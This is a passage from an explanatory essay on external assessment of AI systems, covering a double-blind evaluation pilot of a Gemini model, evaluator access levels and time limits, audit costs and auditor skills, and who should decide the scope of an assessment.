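The 2024 pilot did not achieve the main goal of protecting both sides' real secrets, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts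 about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The Gemini test achieved much of that goal, but it required more trust in Google than the design is meant to need. Some of Google's code stayed closed, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code that handled their prompts, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. *Double Blind Evals*, most of whose authors work for Google or OpenMined, discloses both problems. It identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, since the enclave slows computation by less than 5 per cent.

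The model ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many. The evaluators also had only black-box access, meaning they sent prompts and read the answers. An enclave can protect deeper checks, but only if the developer agrees to run them.

### Time, money and skills

Outside evaluators often get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before their release. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that fail. But longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time, and the model may change before release.

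One security review gives some idea of the labour a wider scope requires. Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days examining Private AI Compute, a Google service that processes users' data in the cloud. They spent 15 of those days on the public report. Even so, the review excluded the phone apps that use the service and the confidential computing platform that part of the service runs on.

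Assessments also require work from a company's own staff, in addition to the assessor's fee. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for putting "substantial effort" into a process with no established template. The four companies gave METR more direct access to unpublished information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had allowed.

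None of these figures measures how much more a wide assessment costs than a narrow one. Measuring that would require assessing the same product under both scopes and comparing the hours and fees. A wider scope doesn't necessarily multiply the cost. If two radiologists each spend two minutes labelling each of the hospital's 3,000 test X-rays, the labelling takes 200 hours. Tracing 60 entries in the vendor's datasheet back to the hospitals that supplied the images would take 30 hours, at half an hour each. But following patients' outcomes for a year, as part of a check on safe use, could easily cost more than both.

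The two cheaper jobs also need different people. The UK government's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that every AI auditor needs to know about risks, regulation and the sector they are auditing. Assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves, because relevant courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Existing occupational standards include many of the right skills but do not set out the combination an auditor needs, and newcomers have no clear route into the work. Small firms find it especially hard to recruit. A wide assessment will therefore usually need a team, which favours large firms.

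### Who decides how much to examine?

Many people argue that the scope should be wider when more is at stake, because time and skilled people are scarce and showing assessors more files increases the risk of a leak. A hospital has little reason to audit the training data of software it buys to plan staff holidays, but much more if the software affects which patients wait.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. For a minor update or a low-risk model, evaluators might have black-box access and basic information. For a large jump in ability, they would get grey-box access and more detail about the developer's safeguards and tests. For a model whose release depends on the results, they would get white-box access and full information. Evaluators would have at least 20 working days at every level.

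Someone has to judge the stakes before the assessment that might reveal them. If a developer calls an update minor, it gets a lighter check, which is less likely to show that the label was wrong. Charnock and colleagues would also let companies vary the kinds of access they give according to their own priorities.

A developer that can choose what assessors examine can leave out the weak parts. The X-ray vendor could invite a thorough accuracy test of version 3.2 and withhold the records showing that it released the two previous versions untested. The hospital would then misjudge how safe the next version was likely to be. Proportionality is a good reason to examine less of a low-risk product, but not to let the developer choose what is examined.

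Developers should still have a say in the scope, because they know the product best and an assessor who charges by the day has a reason to ask for more than the job requires. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to challenge particular requests, and that someone else should rule on the dispute. A law, a standard or the buyer could set the initial scope based on how people will use the system. The assessor could then extend it if something looked wrong, much as EU notified bodies can demand further evidence.

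The hospital has the most influence before it signs the contract. It can list its five claims in the tender, name the evidence it will accept for each, and ask vendors to explain anything they refuse to show. If a vendor withholds its change records, the hospital can still buy from someone else.
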